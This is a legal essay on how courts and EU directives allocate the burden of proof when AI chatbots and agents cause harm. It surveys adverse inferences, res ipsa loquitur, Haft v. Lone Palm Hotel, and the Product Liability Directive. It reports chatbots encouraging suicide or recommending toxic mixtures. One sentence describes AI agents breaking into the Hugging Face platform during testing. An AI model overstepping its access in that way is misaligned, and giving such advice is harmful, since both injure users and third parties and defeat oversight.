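Federal courts now restrict adverse inferences when the missing evidence is electronic, such as a developer's logs. Before December 2015, several federal appeal courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that lost evidence through carelessness. Since then, an amendment to Rule 37(e) has required proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the electronic information (*Rule 37(e)*, *Judicature*, 2015). Allman (2024) notes in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* that the amendment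 created a single standard across the federal courts.

A federal judge can act on a lost log only if the developer had a duty to preserve it and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the claimant cannot restore the log or find a substitute elsewhere. The duty normally arises only when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable.

Suppose the developer in the drain case deletes its logs after 30 days. If the injured man's lawyer first writes on day 90, and nothing earlier had suggested a lawsuit, the developer had no duty to keep the logs and the court can do nothing. If the lawyer writes on day 10 and an engineer forgets to turn off the automatic deletion, the judge can take limited steps to cure the harm to the man's case, such as letting jurors hear about the deletion or stopping the developer from presenting evidence on the same point. The judge must find that someone let the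 deletion go ahead to keep the logs from the man before instructing jurors that they may presume the logs were unfavourable to the developer.

Rule 37(e) applies to the Tumbler Ridge suits in San Francisco and the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting. *Raine* is in state court, where California's model instructions also let jurors consider whether a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence. Neither system helps the claimant much when a developer never created the log.

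### Accidents that suggest negligence

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell on a man walking past a dealer's premises in Liverpool. He could not explain why it fell, and the trial judge ruled against him. The Court of Exchequer disagreed, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless. Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" to expect the injured man to call witnesses from the warehouse to prove carelessness.

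Under res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", courts traditionally ask whether the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it. In most states, a claimant who satisfies this test has met the burden of production on breach. The jury may then find negligence without more evidence, but does not have to. California goes slightly further by treating res ipsa as a presumption, so the jury must find negligence if the defendant offers no evidence of care.

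California also applied the rule to a group of defendants in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra went into hospital to have his appendix removed and woke with a pain in his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't identify who had injured him or how. The state's Supreme Court let him proceed against all the doctors and nurses responsible for him and called on them to explain the injury. At the second trial, those who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused it. The judge still held the defendants liable, and an appeal court agreed.

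*Ybarra* might appeal to someone injured by a chatbot that one company built on another's model, if each company blames the other. But Ybarra had entrusted himself entirely to a medical team, while a chatbot user is conscious and decides what to type. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the decision in other settings.

A more serious difficulty is that a bad answer from an AI model is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) points out that even a well-designed and properly trained AI agent can sometimes make harmful errors. Res ipsa therefore depends on how much more often careless developers' models make a given error than careful developers' models do.

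Suppose all developers have the same number of users, and a careless developer's model encourages self-harm ten times as often as a careful developer's. If half of developers are careless, the chance that a given case of encouragement came from a careless one is 91 per cent. If only one developer in 20 is careless, the chance falls to about 34 per cent. Res ipsa therefore works best for failures that careful developers almost always prevent, and would be poorly suited to a subtle error in a long medical answer.

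### Presumptions the developer can rebut

A rebuttable presumption requires the jury to accept a fact until the other side disproves it or, for weaker presumptions, offers some evidence against it. For example, California presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of injury that occurred. In a 1974 case about failed brakes, the Supreme Court of California said the defendant can rebut this presumption by proving that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to comply would have done.

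This presumption affects breach and is useful only if a suitable statute exists. California now requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A family could try to use the presumption against an operator without such a protocol, but no comparable statute covers most of what general-purpose models do.

In product cases, many states apply the heeding presumption to causation. If a manufacturer failed to give an adequate warning, the court presumes that the user would have read and obeyed one. Without the presumption, the claimant would have to prove how the user would have reacted to a warning the manufacturer never gave.

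The Texas Supreme Court adopted the presumption in *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), a case about an exploding can of refrigerant. The court said a manufacturer could rebut it with evidence that, for example, the user could not read, was drunk or tended to take risks. Developers may be able to get such evidence more easily than most manufacturers, because a user's past conversations may show how he responded to other warnings. In the drain case, the developer could check whether the man had ignored safety advice before.

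The Raines can't count on this presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow sued after her husband took an antidepressant and killed himself. A federal judge in California refused to apply the presumption because the state's courts had not adopted it. Even in a state that had adopted it, OpenAI could try to rebut it with its claim that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

### Making the defendant disprove causation

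Full reversal moves the burden of persuasion, so the defendant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

The classic case is *Summers v. Tice* (1948). According to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, Charles Summers went quail hunting in 1945 with two other men. Both fired towards him at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could prove that both men had been careless, but not whose gun had fired the pellet. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

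*Summers* requires the claimant to show that nobody other than the defendants could have caused the harm. It could apply if a man asked two chatbots the same question, both gave him the same dangerous answer because their developers were careless, and he couldn't remember which one he had followed. It does not fit the usual dispute, which is over whether the user would have come to harm anyway.

The closest precedent for a claimant without logs is the Supreme Court of California's *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). The morning after the Haft family arrived at a Palm Springs motel in June 1961, Morris Haft took his five-year-old son Mark to the pool while his wife, Ethel, went shopping. Another guest saw the father and son playing on rubber rafts, first at the shallow end and later nearer the deep end. Nobody saw them drown, but more than half an hour later the same guest found both of them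 under water at the deep end.

State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none. The motel had done neither. It also lacked depth markings, a life pole and resuscitation instructions. Its negligence was clear, but the jury found for the motel, and Ethel and her daughter appealed.

The motel argued that it could have complied with the law by putting up a sign, which would have made no difference because the Hafts could see that there was no lifeguard. The court rejected this. An owner can easily claim that a swimmer would have ignored a sign, and the swimmer's family can hardly disprove it. Since the motel had provided neither a sign nor a lifeguard, the court judged it by its failure to provide a lifeguard.

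The family still could not prove exactly how the Hafts had drowned, or that a lifeguard would have saved them. But by not employing one, the motel had made a drowning more likely and removed the witness best placed to explain it. The court thought this a stronger reason to move the burden than the one in *Summers*, because a motel without a lifeguard should expect that nobody will see an accident, while the hunters had created the uncertainty only by happening to fire at the same moment.

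The court therefore required the motel to prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths. In a footnote, it gave the conditions for moving the burden in this way:

- there must be a substantial probability that the defendant's negligence was a cause of the accident; and
- that negligence must have made it practically impossible for the claimant to prove causation conclusively.

The court ordered a new trial of the Hafts' claims, at which the motel could still argue that Morris had been careless. If the motel proved this, the claim for his death would fail, because contributory negligence was then a complete bar to recovery in California. Morris's carelessness would not defeat the claim for Mark's death, and the court held that Mark, a five-year-old playing under his father's supervision, had not been careless himself.

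*Haft* may have changed less than it seems. The family had to offer strong evidence of causation before the burden moved, and the court remarked that they might have proved causation even without the shift. Mainly, the shift stopped the jury from guessing in the motel's favour where evidence was missing. At the new trial, the motel would lose on causation if it had no evidence that a lifeguard would have failed.

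Advocate Magazine's *The case of the missing evidence* describes the decision as a narrow exception, and later cases support this. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), unidentified men attacked a courier at an apartment complex with broken gates and no daytime guards. The California Supreme Court left her with the burden of proving that better security would have prevented the attack, and she lost.

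### A developer without a lifeguard

A developer that fails to monitor its chatbot is much like the motel. An automated filter can stop a dangerous answer and record what it found. A developer that never installs one leaves users without that protection and also deprives claimants of the record.

The claimant must first prove that the developer should have had a filter. The Hafts could point to a statute, but someone suing an AI developer will usually have to rely on expert evidence and other companies' practices. If the developer had a good reason not to monitor, *Haft* does not help the claimant.

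The claimant must then show a substantial probability that the filter would have prevented the harm. In *Haft*, it was easy to believe that a lifeguard would have prevented the deaths because the pool was small and the victims were alone in it. The drain case is similar because a filter checks every message. The chatbot recommended a well-known dangerous mixture, and an ordinary filter would probably have caught it before the man saw the answer.

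The Tumbler Ridge suits are harder to fit to this argument. A report to the police would have helped only if other people had acted on it, just as guards would have helped the courier in *Saelzler* only if they had been in the right place. And OpenAI did monitor the first account. Its decision not to call the police may have been careless, but it did not destroy the evidence of what the police would have done.

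*Raine* does not fit well either. The transcripts survive, but it is uncertain whether different replies would have kept Adam alive. Unlike the motel's negligence, OpenAI's alleged negligence did not create the uncertainty, which a court would face however carefully the company had kept its records.

Failing to keep logs is different from failing to monitor, because a developer that ran a good filter but deleted the results has destroyed evidence without making the accident more likely. The nearest precedent is *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), which Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* discusses. A lawyer failed to preserve a car that his client needed as evidence against its manufacturer. The client then sued the lawyer, and a California appeal court made him prove that the loss of the car had not harmed her case.

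But the lawyer owed his client a duty to preserve that evidence, and a developer usually owes its users no such duty. Herbosch suggests treating keeping adequate logs as part of the care that developers already owe. Courts could do this fairly easily for AI agents, because a company can hardly check whether an agent is working safely without a record of what it does. The duty fits less naturally when a company offers private conversations and deletes them at the user's request.

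Herbosch also suggests shifting the burden of proof on causation, as a proposed European directive would have done, or extending the "loss of chance" doctrine that some courts apply in medical cases. Under that doctrine, a claimant recovers in proportion to the chance that the defendant took away. If a filter would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing a $100,000 injury, the claimant would receive $40,000, rather than nothing under the ordinary rule. He might also lose under *Haft*, because the developer would meet its burden by proving a 60 per cent chance that the filter would have failed. Loss of chance suits cases in which the evidence supports an estimate of the chance, but *Haft* is more suitable when the defendant's negligence has made an estimate impossible.

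### When a model malfunctions

*Haft* moves the burden only on causation, and only after the claimant has proved breach. Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine, which would make breach itself easier to prove. The claimant would show that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, without having to prove which safety test the developer skipped or which employee ignored a warning.

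Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human would and its conduct would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people. He thinks either definition would cover a chatbot that causes a suicide by encouraging it, or causes a killing by confirming a user's delusion that his family is plotting to murder him.

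The drain case seems to meet only the definition based on safety expectations. People reasonably expect a chatbot not to recommend making poisonous gas, but a human who gave the same advice by mistake usually wouldn't be committing a crime.

In the milder version, proof of a malfunction satisfies the claimant's burden of production on breach. The case reaches the jury, which may find the developer negligent without expert testimony. The claimant still bears the burden of persuasion, so the jury can also decide that the malfunction is not enough proof. Many states already treat malfunctions this way in product cases. In the stronger version, the judge tells jurors to find the developer negligent unless it proves that it probably was not. The claimant must still prove causation in both versions.

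Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This argument is convincing when a model repeatedly encourages a suicidal teenager over several months. It is weaker when a user spends hours finding a way around the safeguards and gets one terrible answer, since even the best-run companies cannot prevent every such attack. The milder version lets a jury tell these cases apart, and the developer has a strong incentive to bring evidence of what the user did.

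He finds the traditional "exclusive control" test a poor guide for AI models because it does little to separate careless developers from careful ones. A company that runs a closed model has the same control over it whether it tested the model for a year or for a week. A company that has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, but it may have been reckless to publish the weights. He prefers the Third Restatement's question of whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

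The proposal would also help claimants who have the records but cannot find anyone to interpret them. Much of the expertise is inside the large AI companies. Many people at the independent organisations that test models used to work for those companies, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that some still own shares. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to new models, and testifying against one could put that access at risk. Some failures are clear to a jury without an expert, such as a chatbot offering to draft a suicide note.

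One drawback is that claimants who can rely on a malfunction have less reason to investigate the company, so the public may learn less about how it manages risk. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also expects many claimants to investigate anyway, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase the damages.

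### Objections to moving the burden

Holding the evidence is not a wrong, and a rule based only on possession would treat careful developers worse than careless ones because they keep more records. This objection defeats the broad form of the maxim, but not the narrower rules. *Haft* applies only to a defendant that has already been negligent, res ipsa and the malfunction doctrine require an event that suggests negligence, and an adverse inference usually requires misconduct.

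Developers also object that some facts are as unclear to them as to anyone else. Their engineers can describe how they trained a model and what tests they ran, but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. If courts moved the burden on that question to the developer, it might lose because it could not prove something that nobody knows.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, replies that this opacity results from developers' own choices. They often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making models that people can understand and predict, so they should not benefit when the result is unpredictable. Abungu uses this argument to relax the test for foreseeability, but it also applies to the burden of proof.

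The objection that developers cannot fully explain their own models is only partly convincing. Developers had no equally capable model that they could fully explain, because nobody yet knows how to build one. But they chose to sell a product they could not fully explain, and a court could fairly ask them to prove that they tested it well enough to justify that choice. Proving or disproving breach rarely requires explaining why the model gave a particular answer. A developer can defend itself with its test results, its release decision and its response to complaints, all of which it should have. The objection is stronger on causation, where the developer might have to show what a different model would have written.

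The user knows things the developer does not, such as what else he read, whether he had already decided to act and whether he would have listened to a warning. Under the maxim that a party must prove facts peculiarly within his own knowledge, he should have to prove these. The heeding presumption instead assumes that he would have listened unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, so unequal access to evidence cannot justify it. A better justification is that it encourages manufacturers to warn people and spares juries from speculating about how a user would have reacted.

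Courts could deal with this by splitting causation into two questions. The developer would have to prove what a proper filter would have done with the conversation, and the claimant would have to prove how the user would probably have responded. In the drain case, the man could testify that he would have stopped if the chatbot had refused to answer. This works less well when the user has died, because his family may know no more than the developer about what he would have done.

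### Which element each tool can reach

| Tool | What the claimant must show first | What changes | Element affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The developer withheld or destroyed evidence; for lost electronic records in federal court, intent to deprive | The jury may assume that the evidence was unfavourable | Whichever one the evidence concerned |
| Res ipsa loquitur, or the milder malfunction doctrine | An accident or malfunction that suggests negligence | The case reaches the jury without more proof of negligence | Breach |
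| Presumption from breaking a safety statute | A breach of a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm | In California, the developer must prove that it acted reasonably | Breach |
| Heeding presumption | An inadequate warning | The jury assumes that the user would have obeyed a proper one, unless the developer rebuts this | Causation |
| Stronger malfunction doctrine | A clear malfunction | The developer must prove that it was not negligent | Breach |
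| *Summers* or *Haft* | Negligence, and uncertainty of the kind each case requires | The developer must disprove causation | Causation |

Courts don't need any of these tools to move the burden of proving the user's fault, because the developer already bears it in most states. But if the developer claims that the man dismissed a warning and has deliberately deleted the log, the jury may still draw an adverse inference that the log showed no warning.

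*Haft* also makes it harder for a developer to avoid its burden by presenting the user's fault as a dispute over causation. If the developer argues that the man would have mixed the cleaning products whatever the chatbot wrote, it must prove that too. The malfunction doctrine would not shift the burden of proving causation. In *Raine*, it could spare Adam's parents proving why OpenAI changed its instructions to the model, but they would still have to prove that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in his death.

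## The case for presumptions written into legislation

Legislators can set the burden of proof before anyone is harmed, while courts can move it only when someone brings a suitable case and pursues it far enough. The owners of the motel in *Haft* did not learn what they could owe for failing to provide a lifeguard until nine years after the drownings.

With a statutory presumption, a claimant's lawyer can tell at the outset what the client must prove and whether a small claim is worth bringing. A developer can see which records it will need for its defence and start keeping them. The result also depends less on which judge hears the case. Later judges were free to treat *Haft* as a narrow exception, and did, whereas a statutory presumption binds every court in the territory. Judges still have to decide whether a claimant has met its conditions.

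The European Union has gone furthest in writing such rules for AI. Claimants there need these rules more, because courts in most of continental Europe have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents. The EU's two main measures are directives, which set out what the member states' own laws must achieve. The EU abandoned one in 2025, and the other takes effect in December 2026.

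### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) proposed rules for claims based on fault, such as negligence. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023) describes the proposal's aim as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The proposal would have kept each country's definition of fault but changed how claimants prove it.

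The first change was a right to evidence about "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those for uses that the EU's 2024 AI Act treats as especially sensitive, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them could ask the company for evidence and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure. They would need enough facts to make their claim plausible. EU Law Analysis (2023) pointed out that the right was not absolute, because the court had to keep the order proportionate. The court also had to consider trade secrets.

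If a developer disobeyed the order during a suit for damages, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A developer that withheld its test results, for example, would have to prove that it had tested properly. The European claimant would not have had to prove intent, whereas under Rule 37(e) an American claimant has to show that the developer lost its logs on purpose before jurors may presume that the logs were unfavorable to it.

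The second change was a presumption of causation. It applied to all AI systems, but only if:

1. the claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it after a refusal to disclose, and the fault breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage;
2. it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce; and
3. the claimant had proved that this output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

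The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output. For a high-risk system, the defendant could block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, the presumption would apply only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could also rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that something else had caused the damage, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022).

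The presumption therefore covered only the first half of causation. If the man in the drain case proved that the developer had carelessly failed to test its filter, a court could presume that this failure led to the dangerous answer. He would still have to prove that he mixed the products because of the answer. This division is sensible because the developer knows more about its filter and the man knows more about his own reasons. But it would have done little to help Adam Raine's parents, whose hardest task is to link ChatGPT's replies to his death.

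Chatbot cases might have fallen outside the proposal. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a person who acted after considering an AI system's advice, on the ground that such harm is no harder to trace than usual. The drafters probably had professionals like doctors in mind, but a developer would have cited the passage against a man who read an answer and picked up two bottles. General-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk systems, so he would also have had no right to disclosure.

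In *New EU liability rules on AI*, McCormick (2022) called rebuttable presumptions a "comparatively mild tool", which the Commission chose over fully reversing the burden of proof to balance the needs of victims and businesses.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, and did not expect an agreement soon (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc 2026) connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations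 are plausible, since a Commission trying to cut regulation had little reason to keep pursuing a proposal that governments did not want.

### What counts as a product under the new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the measure that survived. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 moved that date forward by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 law, so courts may have to decide when a repeatedly updated chatbot becomes a new product.

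Liability under the directive is strict. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. This removes part of the evidence problem, because he doesn't have to find out what the developer's staff knew. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

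The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems, including those used over the internet. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe.

The same preamble gives a developer a better argument, because it excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. Applying the 1985 law, the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's advice about drains to the column. The man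 could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while a chatbot generates it, and that the filter which should have stopped the answer is itself software. His argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 9 gives a claimant access to relevant evidence that the defendant holds, once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. It applies to every product, not only high-risk AI. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also order a party to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help a claimant who can't afford an expert to read raw logs. The developer can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

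Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds five presumptions.

| What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
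| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. In the drain case, the man would probably argue that the chatbot obviously malfunctioned, since asking a chatbot about cleaning is a foreseeable use and no competent chatbot should recommend making poisonous gas. The developer might respond with test results showing that its safeguards met the standard that people could expect, or with a log showing that the man had tricked the chatbot into giving the answer.

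The last presumption is the most important for AI. The preamble helps claimants somewhat by not requiring them to explain how an AI system's particular features make proof difficult. It is less clear whether the presumption would help a family like the Raines, because Article 10 refers to difficulties caused "in particular" by technical or scientific complexity, while the uncertainty about what a suicidal teenager would otherwise have done is mostly about human behavior. The words "in particular" leave room for other difficulties, but a judge might not accept this one.

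The effect of the last presumption also depends on the country's standard of proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that a chatbot was defective. In California the claimant would win that point without the presumption. A German judge ordinarily has to be practically certain, so the claimant would lose without the presumption and win with it, unless the developer rebutted it. An American state that copied the provision would therefore achieve little, unless its courts read "likely" to mean something less than 50 per cent.

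The presumption for failing to disclose does not apply to a developer that deleted its logs in the ordinary course of business or never made any, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The claimant would then have to use a different presumption. The preamble also helps here by treating a product that lacks a means of recording its operation as breaking a mandatory safety rule, but only where EU or national law requires such recording.

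### Defects that appear after release

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs a closed model can change it at any time, so it remains responsible for the model's safety after release.

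Article 11 is the closest that current legislation comes to last clear chance. Both depend on what the defendant could still have done. But under Article 11 the claimant does not have to prove that the developer knew or should have known about the danger, and can rely on the article whether or not he was careless himself. *Loach* is an even better comparison, because a developer that never built the means to find its model's faults does not benefit from its ignorance.

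The developer's one defence based on knowledge is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science and technology at release or while the product was within its control. It isn't enough that the company itself didn't know. Developers that cannot explain their own models are likely to use this defence often. Member states can exclude it in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

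Article 11 does not fit the main complaint about Tumbler Ridge well, because failing to call the police is not a software defect. It is also unclear how the article applies to published model weights, because a developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as being able to supply updates. The directive exempts open-source software only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

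### Who proves the injured person's fault

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The directive does not specify who must prove that fault. Article 10's list of what the claimant must prove does not include his own carefulness, so national law governs the question. In Germany, as in most American states, the defendant must prove the claimant's fault.

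Another person's fault does not reduce what the developer owes. Suppose the neighbour in the drain case loses €100,000, and a court finds the man who mixed the products 60 per cent to blame. She can collect the full €100,000 from the developer, which may then try to recover some of it from him. In an American state that limits each defendant to its own share, she would get 40 per cent of her loss from the developer.

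A developer cannot rely on its terms of use either, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting its liability to an injured person. The limitation clause that OpenAI raised in *Raine* would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. National law determines whether a claimant also recovers for losses such as pain and distress.

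ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only causes financial loss. If an agent books the wrong flights or makes a bad trade, the customer has to rely on contract or ordinary negligence. A job applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejects is in the same position, although hiring was one of the uses for which the abandoned directive would have given claimants access to evidence.

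Only people can claim, which excludes businesses such as Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The agents were also being tested at the time, and Article 11 lets a developer escape liability by proving that it had not yet placed a product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law here.

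### Which countries have passed it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only three of the 27 had finished. Germany has since joined them. Its parliament passed a law in October, to apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

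| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Passed | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026), Germany (October 2026) |
| Draft law by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Early steps by August 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

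Some countries with drafts, especially Slovakia and the Netherlands, were close to passing them in the summer and may have done so by now. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company and must rely instead on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had worded the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly in their drafts, which might make the presumption easier to use and might conflict with the directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split over disclosure. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's limits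 orders to existing evidence and does not allow fines for disobeying them. A Finnish developer that ignored an order would still face the presumption that its product was defective, so the presumption may matter more there than the order.

These differences weaken the claim that legislation makes the result predictable. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that the differences could lead claimants to shop for the most favourable court. Even so, a developer in 2026 knows far more about what it will have to prove in Germany than about what a Californian judge might decide under *Haft*.

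### The AI Act's logging duties

Legislators can also require developers to create the evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

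Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months is short compared with the three years a claimant has to sue under the Product Liability Directive. Those three years run from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a high-risk system injured him on 1 March 2028, the company might lawfully delete the log that September, and he could still sue in early 2031. Two months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a six-month rule would have allowed a company in OpenAI's position to delete the records behind its ban.

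That rule would not have applied to OpenAI anyway, because the logging duties cover high-risk systems and a general-purpose chatbot is not usually one. The drain case falls outside them for the same reason. The duties are most useful to people rejected by a bank or employer that used AI to decide. These people often have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, and they lost the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given them.

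The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the eight listed categories of high-risk use. For AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. For almost a year after the Product Liability Directive takes effect, claimants will therefore be unable to use a breach of the AI Act's logging rules to trigger the Directive's presumption of a defect.

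### Rhode Island's presumption about an AI system's state of mind

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) has the most unusual presumption of any American bill. It would make a developer strictly liable when an AI system caused an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The claimant would not have to show that the developer had been careless.

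Some wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and it is unclear how anyone could prove that about software. The bill addresses this with a rebuttable presumption. Suppose an AI agent tells a customer that she still owes $5,000, although its records show that she has paid, and she pays again. Fraud requires the speaker to know the statement is false. If a human bookkeeper with the same records would have known, the jury must find that the agent "knew" as well, unless the developer persuades it otherwise. The developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

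The presumption matters less in a case like the drain accident, because negligence usually depends on conduct, not state of mind. It doesn't affect causation.

H 8052 also contains terms that favour developers. A claimant cannot use it if the system's behaviour resulted from negligence by the user or by a business that modified the system. The man in the drain case could probably still use it, because his failure to read the bottles did not cause the chatbot's answer. But if a user's careless instructions led an agent to injure a stranger, the stranger would have no claim under the bill, even if she was blameless. The bill does not specify who must prove whether the user was negligent. Since it makes the absence of negligence a condition of liability, a court might well require the claimant to prove that absence, which would reverse the ordinary rule to the developer's advantage.

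A developer would have a complete defence if it proved that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. It would have another if the system merely performed worse than the user expected, in a way that would not be a wrong if a human did it. An earlier version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied the defence based on the human standard of care only to strict liability. The 2026 bill extends both defences to liability under the common law and existing statutes. Read literally, this could protect a developer whose chatbot replied acceptably to a dangerous user, even if its own staff had carelessly ignored the danger. A claimant relying on a missed last chance could therefore be worse off with the bill than without it.

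### Federal bills and their status

Two federal proposals would also make it easier to sue developers. In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects.

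| Bill | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Strict liability, with a presumption about the AI system's state of mind | Introduced on 27 February 2026 and sent to the House Judiciary Committee; no vote recorded by June |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Easier suits by third parties | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Federal product liability claims for AI | Introduced in September 2025 |

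The entry for Rhode Island is based on *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) from LegiPlex, a legislative database. The AI LEAD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current congressional term ends in early January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act would also give up one advantage of legislation, which is that developers can know the rule before they act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Developers would face new claims over decisions they made before they knew the rule, much as the motel did in *Haft*.

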